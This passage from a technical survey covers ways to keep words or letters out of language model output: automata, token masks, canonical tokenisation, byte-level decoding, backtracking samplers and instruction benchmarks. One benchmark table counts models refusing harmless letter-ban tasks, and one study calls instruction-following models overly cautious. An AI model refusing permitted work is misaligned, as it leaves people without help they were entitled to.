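Under the two-syllable rule, Constrained Text Generation Studio rejects both " mat" and "ron" because each has one syllable. An automaton could instead accept the two tokens in sequence. It would contain every two-syllable word in a pronouncing dictionary as a path of letters. After " mat", it would allow "ron" because the letters continue the path for "matron", but it would forbid a space because "mat" has only one syllable. The model would be limited to words in the dictionary, as with a closed word list, but it could keep its subword tokeniser.

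The software enforces two rules together by running the state machine for each rule side by side. The number of states in the combined machine is at most the product of the two machines' state counts, so a ban on "cat" combined with a five-letter limit needs at most 30 states.

Finite automata cannot check some rules. Checking palindromes of unlimited length, for example, would require storing an unlimited first half. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, note that limiting the length of the output can make such rules checkable. This helps little with palindromes, because an automaton checking one of 20 letters has to distinguish 26¹⁰ possible first halves, or about 141 trillion.

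### The general construction and its cost

Cognetta and Okazaki describe a general way to turn a rule about characters into a rule about tokens. It uses a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads:

1. Write the rule as an automaton A over characters.
2. Build a transducer T from the vocabulary. It reads the characters of a token, writes the token and returns to its start. If a text has several splits, it can produce all of them.
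3. Compose the two, so that T processes only texts that A accepts.
4. Discard the characters, keep the tokens and merge states that behave identically.

In their notation, the result is

MIN(PROJ(A ∘ T)).

This is an automaton that reads tokens instead of characters, and the arrows leaving each state are labelled with the tokens allowed there. For the ban on "cat", it is the table above without the masked entries.

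Converting an automaton into this form can take exponential time, because several arrows with the same label may leave one state. Cognetta and Okazaki prove that the conversion avoids this exponential time here if no state of A has two outgoing arrows with the same label. It then takes time polynomial in the sizes of A and T, and the result needs at most one arrow per token for each state of A.

With GPT-4o's vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, the five states for "cat" have about a million arrows. A list of 10,000 banned eight-letter words could need 80,002 states if no two words shared any opening letters, and therefore 16 billion arrows. Replacing each state's arrows with a mask of one bit per token would take 25 kilobytes per state, or 2 gigabytes in total.

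Koo and colleagues describe this as a problem with every rule that permits nearly any text, since almost the whole vocabulary is then allowed in some states. Their remedy is to compute a few masks in advance and let many states share them. A ban on words suits this approach well. Only the states at the end of a banned word remove anything, and they all remove the same tokens. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a token that starts with a letter consists only of letters, so the mask for these states is simply "tokens that start with a letter". For 10,000 banned words, a program could store this one mask and look up the current word in the list after every token. (It would have to treat accented letters separately, because GPT-2 may write them as two single bytes.)

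The method adds little time. Koo and colleagues compared their program with Outlines, an earlier library, using Google's Gemma models and five patterns such as dates and JSON, a common data format. Their program prepared the JSON pattern in a few milliseconds and each of the others in less than a millisecond, while Outlines took tens of seconds for JSON and a few seconds for the others. During generation, their program added a few microseconds per token and Outlines added tens of microseconds. Both delays are negligible compared with the 20 milliseconds or so per token that models with seven or eight billion parameters needed in Chatzi and colleagues' experiments. None of the five patterns was a word ban, and the nearest was quoted text, which allows almost anything between two quotation marks. During generation, the new program was 6.5 times as fast as Outlines on that pattern and 24 to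 34 times as fast on the rest.

With the masks, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B also followed the required format in every answer. Without them, Gemma 2B followed it in 9% of its answers and Gemma 7B in 65%.

### Libraries and pitfalls

Cognetta and Okazaki name Outlines, Guidance, SGLang and XGrammar as libraries that control output with such patterns. The libraries differ in when they determine which tokens are allowed. Outlines calculates the allowed tokens for every state in advance. According to *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026), XGrammar separates tokens whose validity depends on the context from those whose validity does not, so it can prepare much of each mask beforehand. Guidance checks the text during generation.

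Developers built these libraries mainly for data formats, and a ban on a word takes some effort to express. XGrammar's *Lark Grammar*, a documentation page for its pattern language, lists character classes, alternatives, groups and repetition, but no operator for "anything except this word". The developer has to describe what is allowed instead. For words in lower case, this pattern accepts everything except "cat":

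`c|ca|[abd-z][a-z]*|c[b-z][a-z]*|ca[a-su-z][a-z]*|cat[a-z]+`

The pattern's alternatives correspond to the ways a word can end outside the "cat" state. The developer has to add capitals to each part of the pattern, because XGrammar can ignore case in fixed strings but not in patterns like this one. Even in fixed strings, it ignores case only for unaccented Latin letters. The grammar language can also exclude tokens by number, but this has the same gaps as any other token ban.

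*Pitfalls, Subtleties, and Techniques in Automata-Based Subword-Level Constrained Generation*, a 2025 paper based on an implementation for Llama 2, warns of many subtle problems, some of them in existing libraries, that can make a constrained model perform worse. Other work describes several such problems:

- **Too few tokens allowed.** Koo and colleagues found that Outlines' method for grammars, which can describe nested structures, ruled out some valid ways of splitting the text. Forcing tokens to line up with the units of a format can reduce quality, because the model then can't use the tokens it would normally choose.
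- **Incomplete characters.** A token may contain only part of a character, such as the first byte of é. Vieira and colleagues point out that many packages, including OpenAI's tiktoken, suppress the resulting errors when they turn tokens into text. A checker that relies on the converted text may then compare the wrong characters. An automaton that reads bytes avoids this.
- **Unusual splits.** If the pattern allows only the text "racecar", a model may write "r", "a", "ce" and "car", although it has learned the word as "race" and "car". The text is correct, but the model has to continue from tokens it hardly knows. Cognetta and Okazaki use this example to argue for checking the split as well as the characters.

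A correct implementation still enforces only the rule the developer wrote. Our machine for "cat" would allow "c4t", as well as "сat" with a Cyrillic first letter that looks identical. An automaton can cover misspellings. In a speed test, Cognetta and Okazaki used one that accepts every string within one edit of any of 100 words. Rejecting those strings instead would ban the words and their misspellings, but for a word as short as "cat" it would also block "car", "cut", "at" and "chat".

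### The trap at the end of a word

The letters "cat" break the rule only if the word ends there. The software therefore allows the model to write them and intervenes only when the model is about to start the next word. At that point, the model can continue only by adding more letters to "cat".

Suppose that after "I fed the", a model gives the token " cat" a probability of 40%, and that it would then continue as follows. (All figures are invented.)

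| After " cat" | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| The word ends | 97% | 0% |
| "s" | 2% | 66.7% |
| "nip" | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| "fish" | 0.3% | 10% |
| Other letters | 0.2% | 6.7% |

The probability of "I fed the cats" rises from 0.8% to 26.7%, and that of "I fed the catnip" from 0.2% to 6.7%. As with Hugging Face's rule for "matron", the mask comes too late to lower the 40%. "Other letters" includes strings that are not words, such as "catt".

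In the Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues avoid this problem by masking any token that begins a forbidden stem, but this also blocks harmless words. A character rule can do something similar by forbidding the letters "cat" anywhere. The software then masks the whole token "cat", as well as "t" after "ca". This also rules out "education", "location" and "scatter", and the model may still get stuck after writing "ca" if it would otherwise have continued with "t".

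Adding more forms to the list can make the text worse even though every mask is correct, because the continuations that remain are stranger. If the developer also bans "cats", a model that has written "cat" loses its most likely continuation and writes "catnip" or "catfish" instead. A model that has already written "cats" can continue only with something like "catsuit".

A dictionary of permitted words would prevent "catt" but not "catnip", a real word that doesn't fit the context. An automaton tracks which texts are still possible, but not how likely the model is to produce a sensible one. Sun and Meel (2026) state in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* that existing methods for automaton rules either distort the model's probabilities in this way or give up efficiency.

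### Allowing only canonical tokens

Canonical generation instead keeps the token ban and prevents the unusual splits that the ban would miss. At each step, the software masks every token that would make the sequence non-canonical. Each written form of a word then has only one token sequence in a given position, so a developer can ban the form by listing that sequence.

Four entries are then enough for the four forms of "assume" in GPT-3.5 Turbo's vocabulary, provided that the software masks the last token of the two-token form "Assume" only when the first token precedes it. If the model began to write " assume" in pieces, the software would block the word at the last piece or earlier.

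Running the whole text back through the tokeniser for every candidate token would be slow. Vieira and colleagues prove that BPE needs only a local test: a sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical. If the text so far has passed, the software only has to check the last token, t, together with the candidate, u:

encode(decode(t, u)) = (t, u).

The order of BPE's merges explains which pairs fail. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "he" is number 258 and "th" is number 400, so the tokeniser learned to join "h" and "e" before "t" and "h". When it encodes "the", it joins "h" and "e" before it reaches the merge for "th", and the next merge produces "the", so the pair "th" + "e" can never occur. Similarly, GPT-2 splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing" because "hing" is number 722 and "Th" is number 817. Vieira and colleagues' faster version of the test searches for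 an earlier merge that would have crossed the boundary between the two tokens.

A program could also store the answers for all pairs. Cognetta and Okazaki's automaton of all canonical sequences for a 32,000-token vocabulary had 173 million arrows and took up 4.5 GB. Recording only the forbidden pairs reduced this to 450 MB. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the vocabulary size, and Vieira and colleagues found storing them impractical for large vocabularies.

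Chatzi and colleagues avoid most of the tests. Their program adds a random number from a particular distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and ranks the tokens by the sum, which makes the top token a random draw with exactly the model's probabilities. If that token fails the test, the program moves down the ranking until one passes, which has the same effect as masking all the forbidden tokens first. If canonical tokens have a total probability of c, the program needs fewer than 1/c tests per step on average, which is barely more than one when c is 99%.

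To measure quality, Chatzi and colleagues took answers in which a model had produced a non-canonical token and generated new continuations from that point, with and without the restriction. The table gives their results for German. The scores measure different things in each row, but higher is always better:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, standard | Llama 3.1 8B, canonical | Qwen2.5 7B, standard | Qwen2.5 7B, canonical |
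|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spell-checking | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Rephrasing | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| School maths | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The canonical version scored slightly lower in six of the eight comparisons and higher in none. Only Qwen's drop in translation is larger than the stated margin of error, but together the differences suggest a small loss. Chatzi and colleagues attribute it to the software forcing the model into improbable continuations, the same problem as with "cat". If the model has written " ti" and the software blocks "me", the model has to turn the fragment into something else. The loss affects only answers that would have contained a non-canonical token, so the average loss over all answers would be smaller. The time per token rose by 0–15%.

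Both groups proved that the restriction brings the model's distribution over token sequences closer to that of the training data. Vieira and colleagues found that applying the mask step by step reduced log-loss by 0 to 0.6 bits per text on newspaper articles and by 0.9 to 2.6 bits on Wikipedia, at most about 1% of the total. Chatzi and colleagues caution that the proof does not extend from tokens to the text a reader sees.

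Pre-tokenisation complicates the method because the search pattern can split the same characters differently depending on the surrounding text. In "OpenAI's system", GPT-2's pattern keeps the apostrophe and the "s" together. In "OpenAI Inc.'s system", it groups the apostrophe with the full stop and separates the "s". The pair test does not account for this, and Vieira and colleagues' list of exceptions corrects only the errors they found. A complete solution would also model the search pattern as a transducer, which they leave to future work. Cognetta and Okazaki doubt that this is possible for every modern tokeniser.

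The search pattern also affects the list of banned words. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the token "-red", so a word can split differently after a hyphen, and the translation system in Jon and colleagues' study split its banned word differently after a quotation mark. Canonical generation guarantees one sequence for each position, but the developer still has to find all the positions. It also doesn't stop a token ban from blocking other words by accident. In GPT-2, a ban on " mat" would still prevent "matron". A character automaton has neither problem, so canonical generation is more useful alongside the automaton than in place of it. Canonical generation keeps the model on familiar tokens while the automaton enforces the rule.

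One automaton can enforce both a pattern and canonical tokenisation. Cognetta and Okazaki took 0.45 seconds to restrict the 2,400-state pattern for 100 words and their misspellings to canonical sequences of a 32,000-token vocabulary, once they had built the automaton of all canonical sequences. They warn that the result can become very large if a pattern allows arbitrary text, as a word ban does, so testing each candidate during generation is more practical for a ban.

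### Predicting the next byte

The remaining option is to let the model choose bytes instead of tokens. A program can calculate the probability of the next byte from an ordinary token model, without retraining it. If x is the text so far and b a possible next byte, then

P(b | x) = P(text begins with xb) / P(text begins with x).

To find the probability that a text begins with x, the program adds up the probabilities of all token sequences that cover x. The last token in a sequence may end where x ends or extend beyond it.

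Suppose that at the start of a word, a model gives these probabilities (invented, and without leading spaces to keep the example simple):

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| dog | 50% |
| cat | 30% |
| car | 10% |
| c | 6% |
| ca | 4% |

The probability that the first letter is "c" is 50%, the sum of the last four rows. If the program chooses "c", it then needs the probability that the next letter is "a". The tokens "cat", "car" and "ca" contribute 44%. The token "c", which has the other 6%, ends before the second letter, so the program has to run the model again to see what would follow it. If tokens starting with "a" have a probability of 25% after "c", they contribute another 6% × 25% = 1.5%. The total is 45.5%, and dividing it by 50% gives "a" a probability of 91%.

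The extra computation comes from these additional runs. Every token sequence that ends exactly at the current position requires one, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. A practical program therefore keeps only the most probable sequences, or only the canonical ones. Vieira and colleagues cite algorithms for this conversion that several of them published in 2024.

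Once the program has next-byte probabilities, it can use the character automaton directly. Each mask has 256 entries instead of 200,019, and the five states for "cat" need 1,280 entries in total. The different splits of the word no longer matter, because the calculation has already added their probabilities together.

Models trained on bytes do not need the conversion, but speed is a problem. A token in a large English vocabulary averages about 4.5 bytes, so a simple byte model would have to run about 4.5 times as often for the same text. Recent designs reduce the number of runs by grouping bytes, much as Neitemeier and colleagues' model groups them into words.

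The Byte Latent Transformer, presented by researchers at Meta in 2024, starts a new group of bytes wherever the next byte is hard for a small model to predict. With eight billion parameters, it performed about as well as a comparable Llama 3 model trained with the same amount of compute. Longer groups could cut the computation during generation by up to half, with a small loss in quality. H-Net, introduced by Hwang, Wang and Gu in 2025, learns where to place the boundaries during training. With the same data and compute, a version with one level of grouping outperformed a conventional BPE model, and a version with more levels matched a BPE model twice its size. Neitemeier and colleagues' word-based model and the 2026 model in *Breaking the Token Ceiling* also performed about as well as conventional models while writing bytes.

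Quality is therefore no longer a strong argument against byte models, at least at the sizes tested. Their advantage for word-level rules is that a word has one byte sequence, although accented words can have two because Unicode can store é as one character or as an e followed by an accent. But the byte groups in the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net need not match words, and the model still writes "cat" in three steps. Only the fourth byte shows whether the word has ended. If the software masks the space at that point, the model is stuck as before and can continue only by adding letters or going back to the "c".

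## Checking finished words: backtracking, resampling and plain instruction

Backtracking is an alternative to masking the space after "cat". The software lets the model finish the word, then deletes it and has the model try again if the word fails a check. Checking is easy, because the software only has to look up each finished word in a list of banned forms or a pronouncing dictionary, but deciding how far to go back is harder.

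### Why late masking distorts a text

Masking at the last moment causes trouble because the model has already written a beginning whose likely endings are forbidden. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, under a rule that forbids AA. If the software discarded every AA, then AB, BA and BB would each make up a third of the output. With masking, the model still begins with A half the time and then has to continue with B. AA's 25% therefore goes to AB, which rises to 50%, while BA and BB stay at 25% each.

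The effect is stronger if AB was rare to begin with. Suppose the model follows A with B only once in 10,000 times. AB would still make up half of the masked output, but its share would be about 0.01% if every AA were discarded instead.

*AdapTrack* (2025) derives the general rule. If aᵢ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step i, masking gives a permitted text the probability

P(text) / (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

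Discarding whole texts divides every remaining probability by the same number, so the permitted texts keep their proportions. Masking divides each text's probability by a different number, and texts such as "I fed the catnip" gain most because they pass through a point where nearly everything was forbidden. In the invented example from the previous section, masking raised "I fed the cats" from 0.8% to 26.7%, whereas discarding every text with the word "cat" would have raised it to only 1.3%.

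### How far to go back

According to Melcer and colleagues, several methods follow the same procedure and differ only in how far they go back after an error.

In the shortest form of backtracking, the software deletes only the token that broke the rule and chooses another, which has the same effect as masking. This needs no extra runs of the model, but the earlier tokens that caused the problem remain.

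For rules about words, the natural place to return to is the start of the offending word. In the example, the model writes " cat" 40% of the time, and in 97% of those cases the word ends there. When it does, the software returns to the position before " cat", masks that token at that position only and draws another. The probability of "I fed the cats" stays at 0.8%, close to the 1.3% that discarding would give. Each violation requires a few extra tokens. However, going back one word helps little if the sentence has already made the banned word inevitable, as in "The capital of France is".

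Going back to the start of the text gives the model a chance to avoid such a sentence. The simplest version is rejection sampling, which discards the text and starts again until one passes. It preserves the model's proportions exactly, but can take very long. If each token has a probability p of breaking the rule, a text of d tokens needs on average

1 / (1 − p)ᵈ

attempts. For 200 tokens, this is about 7 attempts at p = 1% and about 28,500 at p = 5%.

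ASAp, a method Park and colleagues published in 2024, also restarts from the beginning, but it stores each rejected text and subtracts its probability at every step that led to it. In the two-letter example, once the model has written AA, the software subtracts AA's 25% from the 50% for an initial A. That leaves 25% for A and 50% for B, or one third and two thirds after rescaling. Since B is now the only option after A, all three permitted texts have a probability of one third, as they should. ASAp is slow when many errors are possible, because it can exclude each one only after encountering it. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents another exact method that avoids repeating rejected texts, and reports that more of its attempts succeed.

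Melcer and colleagues' own method, Approximately Aligned Decoding (AprAD), draws the distance at random. It first subtracts the rejected text's probability, as ASAp does. It then goes through the text from the beginning and keeps each token with the probability

min(1, new probability / old probability).

At the first token it does not keep, the software draws a replacement from the tokens that have become more likely, then continues generating from there. Most tokens have almost the same probability as before, so it usually keeps most of the text. The replaced token tends to be a recent one, at a point where the model had several plausible choices.

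After AA, for instance, the probability of an initial A has fallen from one half to one third, so AprAD keeps the A two thirds of the time and writes AB. Otherwise it replaces the A with a B and lets the model choose the next letter. The overall results are:

| Text | No ban | Discarding every AA, or ASAp | Masking | AprAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AB | 25% | 33.3% | 50% | 41.7% |
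| BA | 25% | 33.3% | 25% | 29.2% |
| BB | 25% | 33.3% | 25% | 29.2% |

AprAD therefore removes half of the distortion in this example. Melcer and colleagues also simulated three-letter texts made of A, B and C. In one test, they banned every text that began with A except AAC. AAC should then make up one text in 19, but masking produces it about a third of the time, because the model still begins with A that often. AprAD reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and correct distributions, which is zero if they are identical, from 0.38 to 0.15.

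All these methods assume that no later text can repair an error, so a filter for "cat" must wait until the word has ended.

### Estimating whether a beginning can succeed

Software could avoid going back altogether if it knew in advance how likely each token was to lead to a violation. If S(t) is the probability that the text will obey the rule after token t, the correct probability of t is

p(t) × S(t) / Σ p(u) × S(u).

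In the example with " cat", S is only 3%, so the token's probability falls from 40% to 2% before the model selects it. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) attributes the distortion from masking to the lack of this kind of lookahead.

Calculating S exactly would require considering every possible continuation, so practical methods estimate it. Melcer and colleagues describe two. Lew and colleagues (2023) sample possible continuations and drop the improbable ones early. Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model with thousands of states, to imitate the language model. They combine this model with an automaton for the rule to calculate the chance of an error. Melcer and colleagues warn that both estimates tend to be inaccurate when almost every continuation soon breaks the rule.

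### Four methods on 25 letter bans

To test AprAD on real text, Melcer and colleagues gave the model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie. They combined each task with a ban on each of the five vowels, making 25 prompts. They then generated an answer to every prompt with each of four methods, allowing up to 200 tokens and 2,000 model runs per answer.

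Four AI researchers who had not otherwise worked on the evaluation each rated 25 answers without knowing which method had produced them. They scored quality from 1 to 5, regardless of whether the answer followed the rule. They also scored how well each answer respected the rule's intent, from 1 to 3, and any answer containing the banned letter automatically received a 1 on this scale.

| Method | Quality | Intent | Model runs per token |
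|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.20 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

When only the prompt told it to avoid a letter, the model wrote well but never followed the rule. Masking kept the letter out but often spoiled the words. Asked for a history of artificial intelligence without an "a", the model wrote of "investiging computionl modeles" and the workings of "the brn". It also used Cyrillic letters that look like the forbidden Latin one. In instructions written without an "i", "inches" became "unches" and "necktie" became "necktube".

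A ban on a letter is the only kind of rule that a token filter enforces exactly, so these errors do not come from under-blocking. The model probably began "investigating" as usual, and the filter then blocked every normal ending because each contained an "a". The experiment therefore shows how badly an exact filter can damage a model's text, which Roush and colleagues' perplexity scores could not show.

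AprAD nearly matched the quality of the unfiltered answers, using about four times the computation. Its answers still contained errors, such as "Choose a well- Press your collar down" in one set of tie instructions. ASAp scored low mostly because of the limit on model runs, which often stopped it after a word or two, such as "To create". The scores are rough because each method had only 25 answers and each answer had one rater, but the difference between masking and AprAD is more than twice its standard error.

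ASAp does much better when violations are rare. In a second experiment, Melcer and colleagues had the code model StarCoder2 15B avoid calling functions that do not exist. Among the tasks where the choice of method changed an answer, 21.4% of programs passed their tests without constraint, 22.1% with masking, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. ASAp needed 1.56 model runs per token and AprAD 1.08. A ban on a few words in ordinary prose is probably more like this case than like a ban on a vowel.

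Developers can also reduce the damage from masking by following several continuations at once. Balasubramanian and colleagues combined their ban on "e" with a beam search that kept 20 candidates. In Llama 3's version of *The Great Gatsby*, 36.4% of words were missing from standard dictionaries, compared with 35.6% in the original, so misspellings were probably uncommon. Their program corrected grammar afterwards, which may have removed some misspellings.

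### Ban lists with thousands of entries

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) applied backtracking to phrases that language models overuse. Allen Roush had proposed filtering tokens in 2022. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often as in human writing. The researchers compiled lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused words and phrases and tried to keep them out of the model's stories.

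Their program, the Antislop Sampler, stores the tokens and their probabilities as the model writes. When a banned pattern is complete, the program returns to the pattern's first token and lowers its probability:

p(new) = p(old) × 10^(−10s).

The strength s ranges from 0 (no ban) to 1 (effectively a complete ban). The program then draws again from only the tokens whose probability is at least a given fraction of the highest probability. If it draws the same token again, it keeps the pattern.

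The paper gives the example of an essay on tapestry weaving with "tapestry" on the list. The model gives the word's token a probability of 99% and the best alternative, "Mural", 0.05%. A strength of 0.2 lowers the probability of "tapestry" to 0.99%. "Mural" has only about a twentieth of that, less than the required tenth, so the model may still write "tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the program suppressed 90% of listed patterns in ordinary stories but allowed them whenever the prompt explicitly asked for them.

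Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with ordinary token bans on 1,000 story prompts. GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100, and Gemma without any ban received 67.8. With token bans on 8,000 patterns, the score fell to 28, and the stories became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The sampler suppressed every pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher than those written without a ban.

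This was a hard test for token bans. Paech and colleagues describe them as blocking the first token of each pattern, which severely over-blocks when the pattern is a phrase of common words. Hugging Face's rule, which masks only the last token of a sequence, would presumably have over-blocked less.

The sampler's main disadvantage is speed. On one Nvidia H100 chip, it produced 69% fewer tokens per second with 1,000 patterns and 96% fewer with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases. They chose patterns that the model uses constantly, and their program generates text in chunks and checks it only after each chunk. The sampler would backtrack far less often for a company that bans a dozen competitors' names.

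Fine-tuning avoids the delay by training the model to produce the patterns less often. Each time the sampler backtracks, it records the text so far, the rejected token and several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" or "Freya". Paech and colleagues' method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), uses these records to raise the alternatives' logits until they exceed the rejected token's by a set margin, and penalises changes to all other logits.

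With 8,000 patterns, FTPO removed 83% of occurrences and left the writing score almost unchanged at 67.5. Direct Preference Optimization, a common training method, removed 81%, but the writing score fell to 54.6. FTPO removed only 66% in Llama 3.3 70B, where the researchers had to restrict the training to avoid damaging the model. Fine-tuning can therefore help a writer reduce clichés, but it is unsuitable for a business that must never use a particular word.

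### Token bans and word checks in Taboo

In their study of the game Taboo, Candussio and colleagues also tested a word check on the same 194 cards as their token ban. The check let the model write freely, compared the stem of each finished word with the forbidden stems, and returned to the word's first token if it found a match.

Unlike the word check, which banned no tokens in advance, the token ban masked every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word. It masked an average of 469 of Gemma 3's 262,145 tokens per card, and 2,171 on the card for "accipicchia", an Italian exclamation of surprise. The forbidden expressions included "per la miseria", and the software treated "per" (for) and "la" (the) as forbidden words, which also blocked "larghezza" (width) and many other harmless words.

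The table gives the share of valid descriptions, and for the two enforced versions also the share that revealed the target word:

| Model | Prompt only | Token ban | Word check | Target revealed, token ban | Target revealed, word check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% | 7.7% | 12.4% |

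With Gemma, the token ban scored slightly higher, by four cards, entirely because fewer of its descriptions gave away the target word. Neither method let a forbidden word through. The wider token mask may sometimes have covered the target too, but the study does not investigate this. A developer could close the gap by adding the target to the list of forbidden words. With gpt-oss-20b in reasoning mode, however, the word check let forbidden words or related forms through on about 1.5% of cards.

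Words were generally easier to guess from descriptions written under either enforced version than from those written with the prompt alone. When Gemma judged its own descriptions, the beginning of the target word was among its ten most likely guesses for 11.3% of cards with the prompt alone, 17.5% with the token ban and 17.0% with the word check. People guessed 23.4% of the words from prompted descriptions and 38.1% from those written under an enforced ban. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model following instructions becomes overly cautious and vague, while an enforced ban leads to more precise paraphrases.

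Part of this advantage may come from descriptions that gave the target away, especially with gpt-oss-20b. Enforcement could also produce wrong descriptions. In one case, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid. Human players did far better, with other people guessing 85% to 95% of the words they described.

### How reliably models obey an instruction

The strongest models in Vasileva's August 2026 test, such as GPT-5.5, did much better than the averages given earlier. GPT-5.5 followed a single rule 98.4% of the time, averaged over all 36 kinds of rule. Vasileva gives no separate success rate for each model on banned letters, but does count the failures, including those on prompts with several rules:

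| Model | Failures | Used the letter in the answer | Refused, using the letter | Other, mostly restating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 146 | 72 | 28 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 144 | 56 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 34 | 397 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 511 | 0 | 0 |

The 15 models together failed 5,267 letter checks, about 49% of the total, so each model faced roughly 700 checks. By this estimate, GPT-5.5 failed about 8% of its checks, but only about 1% of its answers were real attempts that contained the letter. Llama failed about 70% of its checks. The test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which may do better still.

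Bans on words are easier for models to follow. With eight or more rules in the prompt, the 15 models still avoided a forbidden word 87.4% of the time. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a companion chatbot running on an open model. The chatbot almost stopped using the words its instructions prohibited, but 13% of its replies to users still contained a prohibited ellipsis.

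Telling a model not to use a word can make that word more likely. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the Qwen model Rana tested failed to comply. When the banned word was the obvious answer, the instruction lowered its probability by an average of 90 percentage points where the model complied, but only 19 where it failed. Rana suggests filtering the finished output in such cases.

The wording of a letter ban also matters. When Balasubramanian and colleagues asked for a text "without using the letter e", models often just deleted the letter from words. Asking them to avoid words containing the letter worked better.

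Even when a model follows the instruction, its answer may be worse. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven models to explain or analyse something while avoiding commas, the word "the" or other common elements. The models mostly complied, but judges rated their answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive. In a closer check of three models, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. These rules affect almost every sentence, so a ban on one rare word would presumably do less harm.

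The loss was largely avoidable. When the same three models first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to fit the rule, they kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when they answered under the rule from the start. The test did not include the newest models.

### What hosted services allow

Rewriting a finished answer works with any model, because the software only needs the text. Backtracking works only if the software can make the model continue from a partly written answer. To choose a different token, the software also needs either a list of the likely alternatives or a way to mask the rejected token.

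Developers who run an open model themselves can do all of this. To use a model through an API, Paech and colleagues' program needs a text-completion service in OpenAI's format that returns the probabilities of the top tokens. Their speed tests used vLLM, which provides such a service, and they do not list commercial services that qualify. OpenAI's most capable reasoning models do not qualify because they return no token probabilities.

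For such models, the remaining options are to regenerate the whole answer or ask for a correction. Vasileva tested both on prompts with several rules. Taking the best of five answers raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, less than half of the 51 to 54 that five independent attempts should have gained. The models tended to repeat the same mistake. Asking a model to check and revise its own answer gained nothing for Claude Opus 4.7, 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models had to find their own errors in that test, whereas a program that checks finished words can name the offending word when it asks for a rewrite.
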